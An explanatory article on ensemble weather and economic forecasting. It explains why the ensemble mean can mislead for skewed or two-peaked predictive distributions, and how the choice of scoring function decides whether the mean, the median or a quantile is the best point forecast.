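# Why the ensemble mean can mislead about non-Gaussian forecasts, and which probabilistic scores to use instead

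## Ensembles, predictive distributions and the numbers that summarise them

An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts, called members, of the same quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall in one town or next year's inflation. Together the members describe a predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities a forecaster assigns to every possible value of the quantity. Most users want a single number, so forecasters usually summarise an ensemble by its average, the ensemble mean, and evaluators usually compare that mean with what happened. This works well for many quantities, but it can mislead when the distribution is lopsided or has several peaks. The mean can then be a value that the ensemble makes unlikely, and a forecaster can have a more accurate mean than a competitor while issuing worse probabilities.

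### Where the members come from

Weather forecasters have used ensembles the longest because the atmosphere is chaotic. Small differences in its starting state grow into large ones within days, and observations never determine that state exactly. Weather centres therefore run the same model many times from slightly different starting states. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 of these members out to 15 days, plus one "control" member from the unaltered starting state. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, the 50 members differ from the control in their initial state and in small changes to the model's physics.

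The initial differences between ensemble members are small. *Introduction to Ensemble Prediction*, a training course for forecasters from the early 2000s, compares two starting states for the height of a pressure surface several kilometres up. Over most of the map they differ by 10 to 20 metres, which is about the size of the observation error. According to the course, nobody can measure the atmosphere well enough to pick a single starting state whose forecast would consistently beat an ensemble.

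An ensemble's members can also come from several different models. The 62-member "grand ensemble" run by the US weather agency NOAA pools 31 members from a physics-based model with 31 from an AI model (Ocean News, *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*). In initial testing, it consistently outperformed either half alone, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

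With AI models, an ensemble member is almost literally a random draw. ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble produces each member by feeding random noise into the model (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). A new random seed gives a new member, so the number of members is limited only by computing time. The second version, in use since 12 May 2026, generates 51 members four times a day (ECMWF, *AIFS ENS 2.0*).

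Outside meteorology, ensemble members often come from simulation. The forecaster takes a model's forecast for next month, adds an error picked at random from the model's past errors, treats the result as data, and forecasts the month after. Each pass gives one possible future, so a thousand passes give an ensemble of a thousand. *Prediction interval*, a set of online notes on forecasting, describes this method, usually called the bootstrap, and the Victorian Department of Treasury and Finance's *Bootstrapped prediction interval estimation* applies a version of it to economic forecasts. A panel of human forecasters who each submit one number is also an ensemble, and the same arithmetic applies, though people who read each other's forecasts are hardly independent draws.

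That arithmetic treats the members as equally likely draws from one distribution. A good forecast should be calibrated, which *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) defines as the observation being indistinguishable from a random draw from the predictive distribution. *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature* (Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2021) notes that weather ensembles have historically been too narrow, with observations often falling outside the range of the members. The first version of ECMWF's AI ensemble was too wide for a range of upper-air quantities. Treating the members as equally likely draws is still harmless for the definitions that follow.

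### Ten members, worked by hand

Suppose ten model runs give these amounts of rain for tomorrow, in millimetres and in order of size (the numbers are invented):

1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 11, 12

In seven runs a storm passes to the south of the town. In the other three it hits.

The cumulative distribution function (CDF), $F(x) = \Pr(X \le x)$, is the probability that the outcome $X$ is at or below a value $x$. For an ensemble, it is the share of members at or below $x$. Here $F(3) = 0.6$ and $F(4) = 0.7$, and $F$ stays at 0.7 until $x$ reaches 10 mm. The exceedance probability, $1 - F(x)$, is the probability that the outcome is above $x$. Three of the ten members are above 8 mm, so the probability of more than 8 mm is 0.3.

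The quantile for a probability $\tau$ is the smallest value $x$ at which $F(x)$, the probability of staying at or below $x$, reaches $\tau$. The 0.9 quantile of this ensemble is 11 mm.

The density $f(x)$ is the slope of the CDF, in other words the probability per millimetre around $x$. Ten separate numbers have no density, because their CDF climbs in steps, so anyone who wants one has to smooth. A common method, and the one Bertossa and colleagues use, is the kernel density estimate. It replaces each member $x_i$ with a small bell curve of width $h$ and averages the $n$ curves:

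$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,n h}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)^2\right]$$

With $h = 1$ mm, the ten members give a tall peak near 2.3 mm and a lower one near 11 mm.

Now the summaries. The **mean** is the sum divided by the number of members, $50/10 = 5$ mm. The **median** is the 0.5 quantile, with half the probability on either side: 3 mm. The **mode** is the most probable value, the highest point of the density. By simple counting it is 2 mm, which three members share, and after smoothing it is about 2.3 mm. (Counting rarely works on real ensembles, since members with several decimal places hardly ever coincide.)

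No run produced a value between 4 and 10 mm, the range that contains the 5 mm mean. How unlikely the mean appears depends on the width $h$. With $h = 1$ mm, the density at 5 mm is about 18% of its height at the main peak. With $h = 2.7$ mm, roughly the width given by a standard formula here, it is 70%. Both curves have two peaks, and ten members are too few to settle which curve is nearer the truth.

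The **variance** measures width as the average squared distance from the mean, here $162/10 = 16.2$. Its square root is the standard deviation, here 4.0 mm, which forecasters call the ensemble's spread. Many formulas divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ to correct for estimating the mean from the same members, which gives a variance of 18 and a spread of 4.2 mm.

**Skewness** measures lopsidedness. It is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, which here gives $52.2/65.2 \approx 0.8$. Cubing keeps the sign of each difference and gives the far members more weight, so a positive value indicates a long tail on the right. The ten members follow the order textbooks often give for right-skewed distributions, with the mode (2) lowest, then the median (3), then the mean (5), but this order can fail. Von Hippel (2005) gives a counterexample from a US survey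 that asked how many people over 18 live in each household. The answers are skewed to the right, yet their mean is below both the median and the mode.

A distribution with more than one peak is **multimodal**, and one with two peaks is bimodal. Bertossa and colleagues found that bimodal distributions are widespread in ECMWF's temperature forecasts. Skewness can't be used to test for multimodality. For example, an ensemble with five members at 1 mm and five at 11 mm is bimodal but has zero skewness, and its mean of 6 mm is 5 mm from every member.

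### Why the Gaussian case is special

The Gaussian or normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, has the density

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left[-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The exponent is zero at $x = \mu$ and negative everywhere else, so the peak is at $\mu$, and $\mu$ is the mode. The formula depends on $x$ only through its squared distance from $\mu$, so the two sides mirror each other and half the probability lies on each. That makes $\mu$ the median as well. There is no choice of summary to agonise over, because all three are the same number.

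The formula also has only two parameters, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so reporting the mean and variance of a Gaussian forecast is enough to determine every probability and quantile. For example, the 0.9 quantile is always $\mu + 1.28\sigma$, and about two-thirds of the probability always lies within one $\sigma$ of the mean.

Distributions of other shapes don't share this property. The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, illustrates this with 10,000 random numbers from each of four distributions.

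| Distribution | Shape | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Symmetric, one peak | 0.005 | −0.010 | −0.144 |
| Exponential | Skewed right | 1.001 | 0.684 | 0.254 |
| Lognormal | Skewed right | 1.677 | 0.989 | 0.680 |
| Cauchy | Symmetric, very heavy tails | 3.70 | −0.016 | −0.362 |

The modes here are rough because each is the midpoint of the tallest histogram bar; the exponential density, for example, is highest at 0. The gaps between mean and median are real, though. The Cauchy row shows that symmetry alone doesn't keep the sample mean close to the median. A few enormous values, one of them near 89,000, pull the sample mean far above almost all of the data, and the distribution has no true mean for it to converge to.

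If someone reports the ten rainfall members only as "mean 5 mm, spread 4 mm", a recipient who assumes a Gaussian distribution will calculate an 11% probability of negative rainfall. They will also calculate a 49% probability of amounts between 4 and 10 mm, where the ensemble has no members. Their probability of more than 8 mm will be 23%, fairly close to the ensemble's 30%, but that agreement is a lucky result of the threshold chosen.

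The custom of reporting the mean and the spread is partly historical. The meteorologist Edward Epstein, an early advocate of probabilistic weather prediction, worked out how to calculate the mean, variance and covariance of a forecast distribution without running many separate forecasts. *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction* describes this history. The custom is also practical, because a map can show two numbers per location but not fifty. Averaging also smooths away the features on which the members disagree, which makes the mean hard to beat as a single forecast. Bertossa and colleagues note that the focus on mean and variance assumes Gaussian distributions, "explicitly or implicitly".

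The spread does, however, have one use that doesn't depend on the bell curve. If the outcome behaves like one more ensemble member, then over many forecasts the typical error of the ensemble mean should roughly match the spread. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather ensemble, gives the error for $M$ members as about $\sqrt{(M+1)/M}$ times the spread, or 5% more than the spread when there are ten. This also holds for skewed and two-peaked distributions, so a mean and a spread can correctly indicate the average size of the errors and still give a wrong picture of which outcomes are likely.

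### Measuring the error of a point forecast

A point forecast is a single number issued as the forecast, whether it comes from an ensemble or not. Three measures dominate the checking of such numbers. Write $x_i$ for the point forecast in case $i$, $y_i$ for the outcome, and $n$ for the number of cases. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i - y_i| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2}$$

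MAE and RMSE are both in the unit of the forecast, and smaller values are better. RMSE gives large errors more weight because it squares them. Four forecasts that miss by 1, 1, 1 and 5 mm have an MAE of 2 mm and an RMSE of 2.6 mm. For global maps, ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements* weights each grid point by the cosine of its latitude, since the points are closer together towards the poles.

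The third measure is a correlation. Correlating raw forecasts with raw outcomes flatters everyone, since any forecast that makes July warmer than January will correlate well with the weather. Forecasters therefore subtract the long-term average $c_i$ for the place and season first, as ECMWF (2015) explains, and compare only the departures from it, the anomalies. With $a_i = x_i - c_i$ for the forecast anomaly, $b_i = y_i - c_i$ for the observed one, and bars for averages over all cases, the anomaly correlation is

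$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

The anomaly correlation coefficient runs from −1 to +1. Weather forecasters treat 0.6 as the minimum for a forecast to be useful in placing large weather systems. At ECMWF, the control forecast typically falls to that level around day 8 or 9, and the ensemble mean around day 10. ECMWF takes this as support for preferring the ensemble mean in practice.

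The result is sound on its own terms, but when the point forecast is the ensemble mean, the RMSE, the MAE and the anomaly correlation use nothing else about the ensemble. Replacing the ten rainfall members with ten runs that all give exactly 5 mm would leave all three scores unchanged, even though the original ensemble gives a 30% chance of a storm and the replacement gives none. Anyone who issues or judges such forecasts therefore needs to decide which summary to report when the mean, median and mode differ, which score to use to assess the whole distribution, and how to judge the probabilities of rare, extreme outcomes.

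## Checking whether the ensemble mean is a likely outcome

A forecaster can't tell from the mean and spread whether an ensemble's distribution has one peak or two, so any check has to start from the individual members.

### A temperature forecast with two peaks

Suppose a storm has a 25% chance of reaching a town next Tuesday. If it arrives, it brings mild air and a temperature around 3 °C. If it passes by, the air stays around −3 °C. Either way, the temperature varies around its centre as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Writing $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ for a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the predictive distribution is

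$$0.75\,N(-3,1) + 0.25\,N(3,1)$$

(Bertossa and colleagues use this same mixture to compare scoring methods.)

The mean is $0.75\times(-3) + 0.25\times 3 = -1.5$ °C. The variance is 7.75, of which 1 comes from the variation within each case and $0.75\times 0.25\times 6^2 = 6.75$ comes from the 6 °C difference between the two cases. The standard deviation is therefore 2.78 °C, mostly because it is uncertain whether the storm will arrive. The median is about −2.57 °C.

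Here are the probabilities for several temperature ranges, next to those of a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

| Temperature | Two-peak forecast | Gaussian with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Below −2 °C | 63% | 43% |
| −2 to −1 °C | 10% | 14% |
| −1 to 1 °C | 2.3% | 24% |
| 1 to 2 °C | 3.4% | 8% |
| Above 2 °C | 21% | 10% |

For a road crew worried about temperatures close to freezing, the Gaussian would give a probability ten times too high. For a thaw above 2 °C, it would give half the true probability. The error would barely matter to someone who only needs to know whether it will freeze, since the Gaussian gives a 70% chance of temperatures below zero and the true figure is 75%.

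The density at the mean, −1.5 °C, is about a third of the density at the main peak and almost the same as at the smaller peak at 3 °C, so the mean is not the least likely value in this forecast. Between the peaks, the density is lowest at about 0.2 °C, where it is roughly an eightieth of its height at the main peak. If the two cases had equal weights, the mean would be exactly 0 °C, at the bottom of the trough. The unequal weights move it onto the side of the larger peak. In this example, the mean misleads mostly when a reader takes it as the centre of a bell curve.

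### Looking for a second peak in fifty members

Real forecasts come as a list of members, so the first step is to sort them and plot them, either as dots on a line or as a CDF, where a gap between two groups appears as a flat stretch. It also helps to count the members in a few intervals and compare the counts with those expected from a Gaussian. Of fifty members drawn from the forecast above, about one would fall between −1 and 1 °C, compared with twelve for the Gaussian. Counting only the members close to the mean works less well, because about seven would fall within 0.7 °C of the mean of −1.5 °C, compared with ten for the Gaussian, and that difference is too small to look suspicious.

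For thousands of forecasts, an automatic test is necessary. The one that Bertossa and colleagues designed starts by smoothing the members with a kernel density estimate. It then classes a 50-member forecast as bimodal if it meets three criteria:

1. The smoothed density has two peaks with one trough between them.
2. At least five members lie on each side of the trough.
3. At least one of the peaks is more than 1.18 times as high as the trough, which means that the trough is at most about 85% of that peak's height.

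The second and third criteria guard against false peaks, which can appear because random draws clump. Bertossa and colleagues drew 10,000 artificial ensembles of 50 members from pairs of equally weighted Gaussians, starting with pairs so close together that the true distribution had a single peak. The smoothed density still had two peaks in about 20% of those ensembles. Adding the other two criteria cut the false-positive rate to about 5%. The test found nearly all the true two-peaked cases when the centres were more than four standard deviations apart, but it was much less reliable between two and four. Mixtures with unequal weights gave a similar false-positive rate, as long as their centres were close together.

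Smoothing can also make the trough between two peaks look too shallow. Bertossa and colleagues set the kernel width by Scott's rule, which multiplies the spread by $n^{-1/5}$, and they note that this is too wide for bimodal distributions. In the storm example with fifty members, the rule gives a width of about 1.3 °C, which is wider than either peak's own standard deviation because the spread includes the distance between the peaks. After smoothing, the main peak is about five times as high as the trough, while the true ratio is about eighty. So it makes sense to redraw the curve with a narrower kernel and see whether the trough deepens or the peaks break up into noise.

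### How often temperature forecasts have two peaks

Bertossa and colleagues applied the test to ECMWF's 46-day forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground, issued every Monday and Thursday, with data from December 2015 to January 2021. On global average, the test classed 9.1% of forecasts as bimodal in the first week, 10.2% in weeks two and three, and 8.9% in weeks four and five. The rate passed 30% in parts of central South America, the North Atlantic and the Antarctic Peninsula. Bimodal forecasts were more common in winter than in summer, and over the ocean than over land.

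Over land, however, the peaks were further apart. In winter forecasts for much of Canada and northern Russia, they averaged more than 15 °C apart. In some regions the higher peak was up to four times as high as the trough, and the ensemble mean usually lay close to that trough. In southern Australia in summer, the test found two peaks in 15 to 20% of forecasts, about 10 °C apart. The warmer peak could lie above the temperature at which wildfires become a serious risk, but a Gaussian fitted to the same members would spread its probability over the whole range and could make that risk look very low.

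If 5% of single-peaked forecasts fail the test by chance, chance could account for a little under half of the bimodal forecasts at a typical location. Where 30% of forecasts test as bimodal, it could account for about one in eight of them. The regional maxima are therefore much stronger evidence than the global average, and a single positive result for a typical location in an ordinary week is almost as likely to be false as true. Bertossa and colleagues left the comparison with observations to later work, so their rates describe ECMWF's ensemble and perhaps not the atmosphere.

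According to *Basic ensemble Products*, a page in ECMWF's guide for forecasters, temperature at a given point usually has a fairly symmetric, Gaussian distribution. That is compatible with these results, since nine in ten forecasts had a single peak. But this general description is of little help in forecasting for the Antarctic Peninsula.

Skewness, like peaks, is hard to detect in a small ensemble. For draws from a Gaussian, the standard error of the skewness is roughly $\sqrt{6/n}$, which is 0.35 for 50 members and 0.08 for 1,000. A skewness of 0.5 in a 50-member ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the underlying distribution is skewed. Kondo and Miyoshi (2019), in *Non-Gaussian statistics in global atmospheric dynamics*, ran a simplified global model with 10,240 members and then took subsets. With 80 members, the maps of skewness were mostly sampling noise, and they needed about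 1,000 members for usable maps.

A small ensemble can also miss a real group. At one point east of Japan, Kondo and Miyoshi found 76 of the 10,240 members in a separate cluster, far colder than the rest. A random sample of 50 members would include none of them about 69% of the time. A single peak in 50 members is good evidence against a second peak that holds a quarter of the probability, but almost no evidence against one that holds 1%.

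### What splits an ensemble in two

The numbers alone are often ambiguous, so it helps to look for a meteorological reason for the split. The most common reason is probably the one in the storm example. Bertossa and colleagues describe an ensemble in which some members develop a cyclone that draws in warm air on its eastern side, while the others develop no cyclone and stay as they were. The contrast between warm and cold air masses is stronger in winter, so the two groups separate faster and further, which fits the higher winter rates.

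Open water keeps the air above it close to the freezing point, but sea ice insulates the air from the water and lets the air get much colder. If ensemble members place the ice edge in different locations, the temperature forecast can therefore have one peak near freezing and another far below it. The atmosphere also has regimes, which are large-scale patterns that recur and persist for days or weeks, and different members can end up in different regimes.

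These explanations began as hypotheses based on maps. To test them, Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues (2022), in *Bimodality in Ensemble Forecasts of 2-Meter Temperature*, recorded which members were in the cold peak and which were in the warm peak of each bimodal forecast. They then grouped the forecasts that divided the members in the same way. Although the procedure used no information about location, the groups tended to be compact areas that grew and then shrank over time. This isn't conclusive on its own, because neighbouring places share the same fifty model runs, and an accidental split in one place would tend to appear in nearby places too.

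The link to recognisable weather is better evidence. *Coherent Bimodal Events in Ensemble Forecasts of 2-m Temperature* (Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2023) links the South American cases to air flow blocked by the Andes, the Southern Ocean cases to a large atmospheric wave meeting sea ice, and the North Atlantic cases to a displaced subtropical high. The paper's 2022 preprint had attributed the North Atlantic cases to waves breaking near the Gulf Stream, so the causes are still somewhat tentative.

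Kondo and Miyoshi tracked the temperatures in their ensemble at a point in the tropical Pacific. At 06:00 the temperatures were almost perfectly Gaussian, but six hours later they had two clear peaks. In this model, convection (the rising of warm, moist air that produces showers) starts when humidity passes a fixed threshold. Members that crossed the threshold produced rain, which warmed and dried the air, while members that fell just short did not. This turned a small, smooth difference in humidity into a large difference in temperature. Twelve hours later the two peaks had almost gone.

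Kondo and Miyoshi found non-Gaussian distributions over more of the globe, and in wind as well as temperature, when they used a more realistic model with real observations. This suggests that the peaks are not just an artifact of the on-off switch in the first model's code.

### What makes an ensemble lopsided

Ensemble forecasts are often skewed simply because many quantities can't go below zero. If the ensemble mean is 3 mm of rain, a member can be 30 mm above it but no more than 3 mm below it. Wind speed has the same lower limit. The effect weakens when the whole ensemble is far from the limit, so forecasts of the same quantity can be strongly skewed on one day and nearly symmetric on another.

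Growth by percentages is the other main source, and it matters most in economics and finance. For example, an asset starts at 100 and each year either gains 50% or loses a third, with equal probability. A gain and a loss cancel, so the median after twenty years is still 100. The mean is 496, because the average yearly factor is $(1.5 + 0.667)/2 \approx 1.083$ and $1.083^{20}$ is nearly 5. About three-quarters of the possible paths end below that mean.

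On a logarithmic scale the yearly changes add instead of multiplying, and sums of many independent changes tend towards a Gaussian. A forecaster who suspects multiplicative growth can therefore take logarithms of the ensemble members and check whether the skewness disappears.

The same thing happens in systems that fluctuate without growing. Sardeshmukh and Sura illustrate this with a linear system driven by random pushes. Pushes of a fixed typical size produce a Gaussian distribution. Adding pushes whose size depends on the system's state makes the distribution skewed if the two kinds of push are correlated.

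### Averaging storms that are in different places

The ensemble mean can also mislead on a map, even when the members differ only in where they place a storm. Suppose half the members predict 40 mm of rain in town A and none in town B, and the other half predict the reverse. The ensemble mean is 20 mm in both towns, which no member predicts. If drains overflow at 30 mm, the mean map shows no flood, although every member predicts a flood in one of the towns.

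Mapping the median instead of the mean doesn't solve the problem. If the same storm could hit any of five towns, with a fifth of the members placing it over each, the median is zero everywhere. Separate probabilities for each town are better but still incomplete. With two towns, a 50% chance of flooding at each could describe one storm that will hit either A or B, or two independent storms, which would give a 25% chance of no flood and a 25% chance of two. Anyone who has to place a single rescue team needs the joint forecast.

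Weather forecasters often see ensemble means that don't resemble any member. ECMWF's guide describes an ensemble in which every member has an intense low-pressure system with gale-force winds, but in a different position. Averaging the members produces a single shallow depression with weak winds. In a real five-day forecast for 15 June 2017, the members had lows with closed 990 hPa contours scattered over the Atlantic, while the innermost contour of the mean was 995 hPa. The ensemble gave a high probability of winds of at least 10 m/s west of Ireland, stronger than the mean pressure map would suggest.

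The problem is worse for rain, because heavy rain falls in small areas with sharp edges. Clark (2017), in *Generation of Ensemble Mean Precipitation Forecasts from Convection-Allowing Ensembles*, describes forecasts for 6–7 May 2015, when more than five inches (127 mm) fell in parts of Kansas and Nebraska. One member of a ten-member ensemble predicted over five inches in east-central Nebraska, another predicted just over two, and the locations differed. The maximum in the ensemble mean was much lower than the maxima in the individual members. Averaging also spreads light rain over large areas where few members predict it.

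One repair, probability matching, keeps the pattern of the mean map but replaces its amounts. The method ranks the map's grid points from wettest to driest and the pooled amounts from all $n$ members from largest to smallest. It then keeps every $n$th amount and assigns the largest to the wettest point, the next largest to the second wettest, and so on. Clark found that doing this for the whole United States at once can put amounts forecast for Florida in the Midwest. In the Nebraska case, the matched map had a larger area with more than an inch of rain than any of the ten members did. Ranking only the points within 126 km of each location largely fixed this.

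Lee, Brewster and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Aligned Mean*, go further and shift the members' rain areas towards a common position before averaging. On 29 days in summer 2023 this improved forecasts of heavy rain, and for one flood it gave a coherent band of rain close to what fell. But the method still produces only one rain map. One version compares every pair of members and moves each member by its average shift. If towns A and B were close enough for the method to match the two storms, this version would place one intact 40 mm storm halfway between the towns, where no member has any rain.

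### The case for the mean

With all this against it, the mean survives in daily use for good reasons. Write $\bar x$ for the mean of the $n$ members $x_i$, and $y$ for the outcome. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y)^2 = (\bar x-y)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The last term is the ensemble variance. Whatever the outcome, the squared error of the mean is smaller than the average squared error of the members by exactly this variance. If the storm hits town A, the mean has a squared error of 400 in each town, while a randomly chosen member has an average squared error of 800. The identity holds for every shape of distribution, so a low squared error is not evidence that the mean was a likely outcome.

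The physical argument for the mean is that averaging filters out unpredictable detail. Clark thinks this works well for large-scale patterns such as the height of pressure surfaces. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Forecasting*, the mean keeps its advantage over the control forecast however large the spread is, and it changes less from one day's forecast to the next. That consistency helps users who change their plans with every update.

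ECMWF recommends using probabilities rather than the ensemble mean when the spread is large, particularly for rain and cloud. An averaged map isn't a physically consistent state of the atmosphere, so the average cloud may not match the average rain.

Averaging can also distort relationships between quantities over time. *The curious case of a strong relationship between ENSO and Indian summer* concerns seasonal forecasts whose members often agree about El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, but disagree about other influences on the climate. Averaging keeps the El Niño signal but weakens the others, which raises the correlation between El Niño and Indian monsoon rain. Anyone studying how two quantities are related in a model should calculate the relationship within individual members.

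A reasonable rule is to use the ensemble mean only for maps of broad features or for quantities whose forecast distribution has a single, roughly symmetric peak, and to show the spread with it.

### What to show in its place

Quantiles are the obvious way to summarize a skewed forecast with one peak. "Most likely dry or nearly so, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 11 mm" is short and doesn't assume a bell curve. Quantiles need more care when a forecast has two peaks. In the storm example, the 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90% quantiles are −4.1, −3.4, −2.6, 0.2 and 3.3 °C. The upper quartile is almost exactly at the bottom of the trough between the peaks. The box in a box plot would run from −3.4 to 0.2 °C, so a reader could easily take 0 °C for a fairly ordinary outcome. Finer steps help because the jump of nearly four degrees from the 70% quantile (−1.5 °C) to the 80% quantile (2.2 °C) is hard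 to overlook.

Describing the two cases separately is simpler: a 75% chance that the storm misses, with a temperature of about −3 °C, and a 25% chance that it hits, with a temperature of about 3 °C, give or take a degree in both cases. UCAR's *EPS Products Reference Guide*, a training guide for forecasters, likewise treats the local means within each peak as the likely outcomes of a bimodal forecast. If the user has a threshold, the forecast should also include the probability of exceeding it, which is 21% here for a threshold of 2 °C.

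For maps, the equivalent is to cluster similar members into groups. ECMWF's guide shows a five-day forecast for 24 May 2017 with the ensemble reduced to three groups. ECMWF's *Clustering* describes two ways to represent a group, by its mean or by a representative member, the one closest to the group's centre. The group mean smooths away some detail, but less than the full ensemble mean does, because the group's members are alike. The representative member is a complete and physically consistent forecast, but its small-scale detail is no more trustworthy than any other member's. The share of members in each group serves as that group's probability.

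Most clustering methods will divide even a Gaussian ensemble into groups, so finding three clusters doesn't prove that the distribution has three peaks. Clusters for a whole region also may not suit a particular place. According to ECMWF's *ENS cluster products*, the daily scenarios are based on the height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere, and two members with nearly the same large-scale flow can still place a thunderstorm over different towns. For a local decision, it is safer to group the members by the local quantity or to look through the individual maps, which ECMWF shows side by side as "postage stamps" for this purpose.

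## Choosing between the mean, the median and the mode

The best single-number forecast depends on how errors are penalised. A scoring function, also called a loss function, $S(x,y)$ gives the penalty for forecasting $x$ when the outcome is $y$. For a given predictive distribution, the best point forecast is the $x$ with the lowest expected penalty when the outcome $Y$ follows that distribution.

### The loss that goes with each summary

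With squared error, the expected penalty for any candidate $x$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-x)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}[Y]-x)^2$$

The forecaster can't change the variance, and the second part is zero only when $x$ is the mean. So the mean minimises expected squared error for a distribution of any shape, as long as the variance is finite.

With absolute error, the best forecast is the median. Raising the forecast $x$ slightly increases the error for every outcome below $x$ and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above it, so the expected error falls as long as more than half the probability lies above $x$. In the ten-member rainfall ensemble (1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 mm), the median of 3 mm has an average absolute error of 3.0 mm. Moving the forecast to 4 mm adds 1 mm of error for six members and removes 1 mm for four, so the average rises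 to 3.2 mm. At the mean, 5 mm, it is 3.6 mm. If the wettest member had 120 mm instead of 12, the median would still be 3 mm, but the mean would rise to 15.8 mm.

Often a miss on one side costs more than a miss on the other. The quantile loss handles this with two different slopes:

$$S_\tau(x,y) = \begin{cases} (1-\tau)(x-y) & \text{if } x \ge y \\ \tau\,(y-x) & \text{if } x < y \end{cases}$$

Raising $x$ slightly now increases the loss by $(1-\tau)$ per unit for outcomes below $x$, which have probability $F(x)$, and reduces it by $\tau$ per unit for those above. The two effects balance when $(1-\tau)F(x) = \tau(1-F(x))$, which simplifies to $F(x)=\tau$, so the best forecast is the $\tau$ quantile. A shop that loses £1 on each unsold item and £9 on each missed sale should stock the 0.9 quantile of demand.

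The median can be unstable when an ensemble has two peaks. With five members at 1 mm and five at 11 mm, every value from 1 to 11 mm has the same average absolute error, 5 mm. Adding a member at 1 mm makes the median 1 mm, while adding it at 11 mm makes the median 11 mm, so two nearly identical ensembles can have medians 10 mm apart.

### One skewed forecast, three different answers

Suppose the cost of a repair, in thousands of pounds, has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is Gaussian. Let the median be 10 and the standard deviation of the logarithm be $\sigma = 1$. With $\mu = \ln 10$, the standard formulas give

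$$\text{mode} = e^{\mu-\sigma^2} \approx 3.7, \qquad \text{median} = e^{\mu} = 10, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2} \approx 16.5$$

Here is how the three numbers would perform over many such repairs.

| Forecast | Chance that the cost is higher | Chance that the cost is within 1 of the forecast | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 3.7 | 84% | 13% | 25.1 | 13.2 |
| Median, 10 | 50% | 8% | 22.6 | 11.3 |
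| Mean, 16.5 | 31% | 4% | 21.6 | 12.6 |

The mean, 16.5, has the lowest RMSE, but the cost has only a 31% chance of exceeding it, and the probability density there is about a third of its value at the mode. Someone who wants to know what one repair will probably cost would find the mean a strange answer.

A finance director who has to pay for a hundred such repairs should still use the mean, because expected values add up, giving an expected total of about 1,650. A hundred medians add up to 1,000, and a budget of that size would almost certainly run out if the costs are independent. This is a better argument for the mean than its RMSE, and it applies wherever the user cares about a total, such as annual rainfall into a reservoir or claims on an insurer.

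### How a perfect forecaster loses to a constant

Evaluators often ask for "a forecast" and choose the error measure later. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) uses a simulation to show how misleading the results can be. It simulates a volatile daily asset value $Y_t = Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ that changes every day. Each day's variance is 0.05, plus three-quarters of the previous day's variance, plus a fifth of the previous day's asset value, so a high value makes another one more likely the next day.

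Three forecasters each predicted the next day's value, $Y_t$, 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the true mean of $Y_t$, which is $\sigma_t^2$, and forecasts it. The "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. A fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", knows what the statistician knows and also learns the scoring function in advance.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error, $\lvert x-y\rvert/y$ | Relative error, $\lvert x-y\rvert/x$ |
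|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the first three, the statistician scores best only on squared error. The pessimist scores best on absolute error and percentage error, and the optimist on relative error.

The absolute errors result from the skewness of the outcomes. On any day the outcome is $\sigma_t^2$ times the square of a standard Gaussian variable, so its median is only $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$. It falls below its mean 68% of the time, so the statistician's forecasts are usually too high. The outcomes average 1 in the long run, so a forecast of zero every day would have a mean absolute error of 1, and the pessimist's forecast of 0.05 does slightly better. The pessimist wins only narrowly, but a forecaster who knows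 the exact distribution shouldn't score about the same as one who issues the same number every day.

Relative error divides by the forecast, so it penalizes forecasts that are too high less than forecasts that are too low. When the forecast is 5 and the outcome is close to zero, the relative error is only about 1. When the forecast is 0.05 and the outcome is an ordinary 1, it is 19. Percentage error divides by the outcome instead. Some of these outcomes are so close to zero that almost any forecast has an enormous percentage error, and the expected score improves as the forecast gets smaller.

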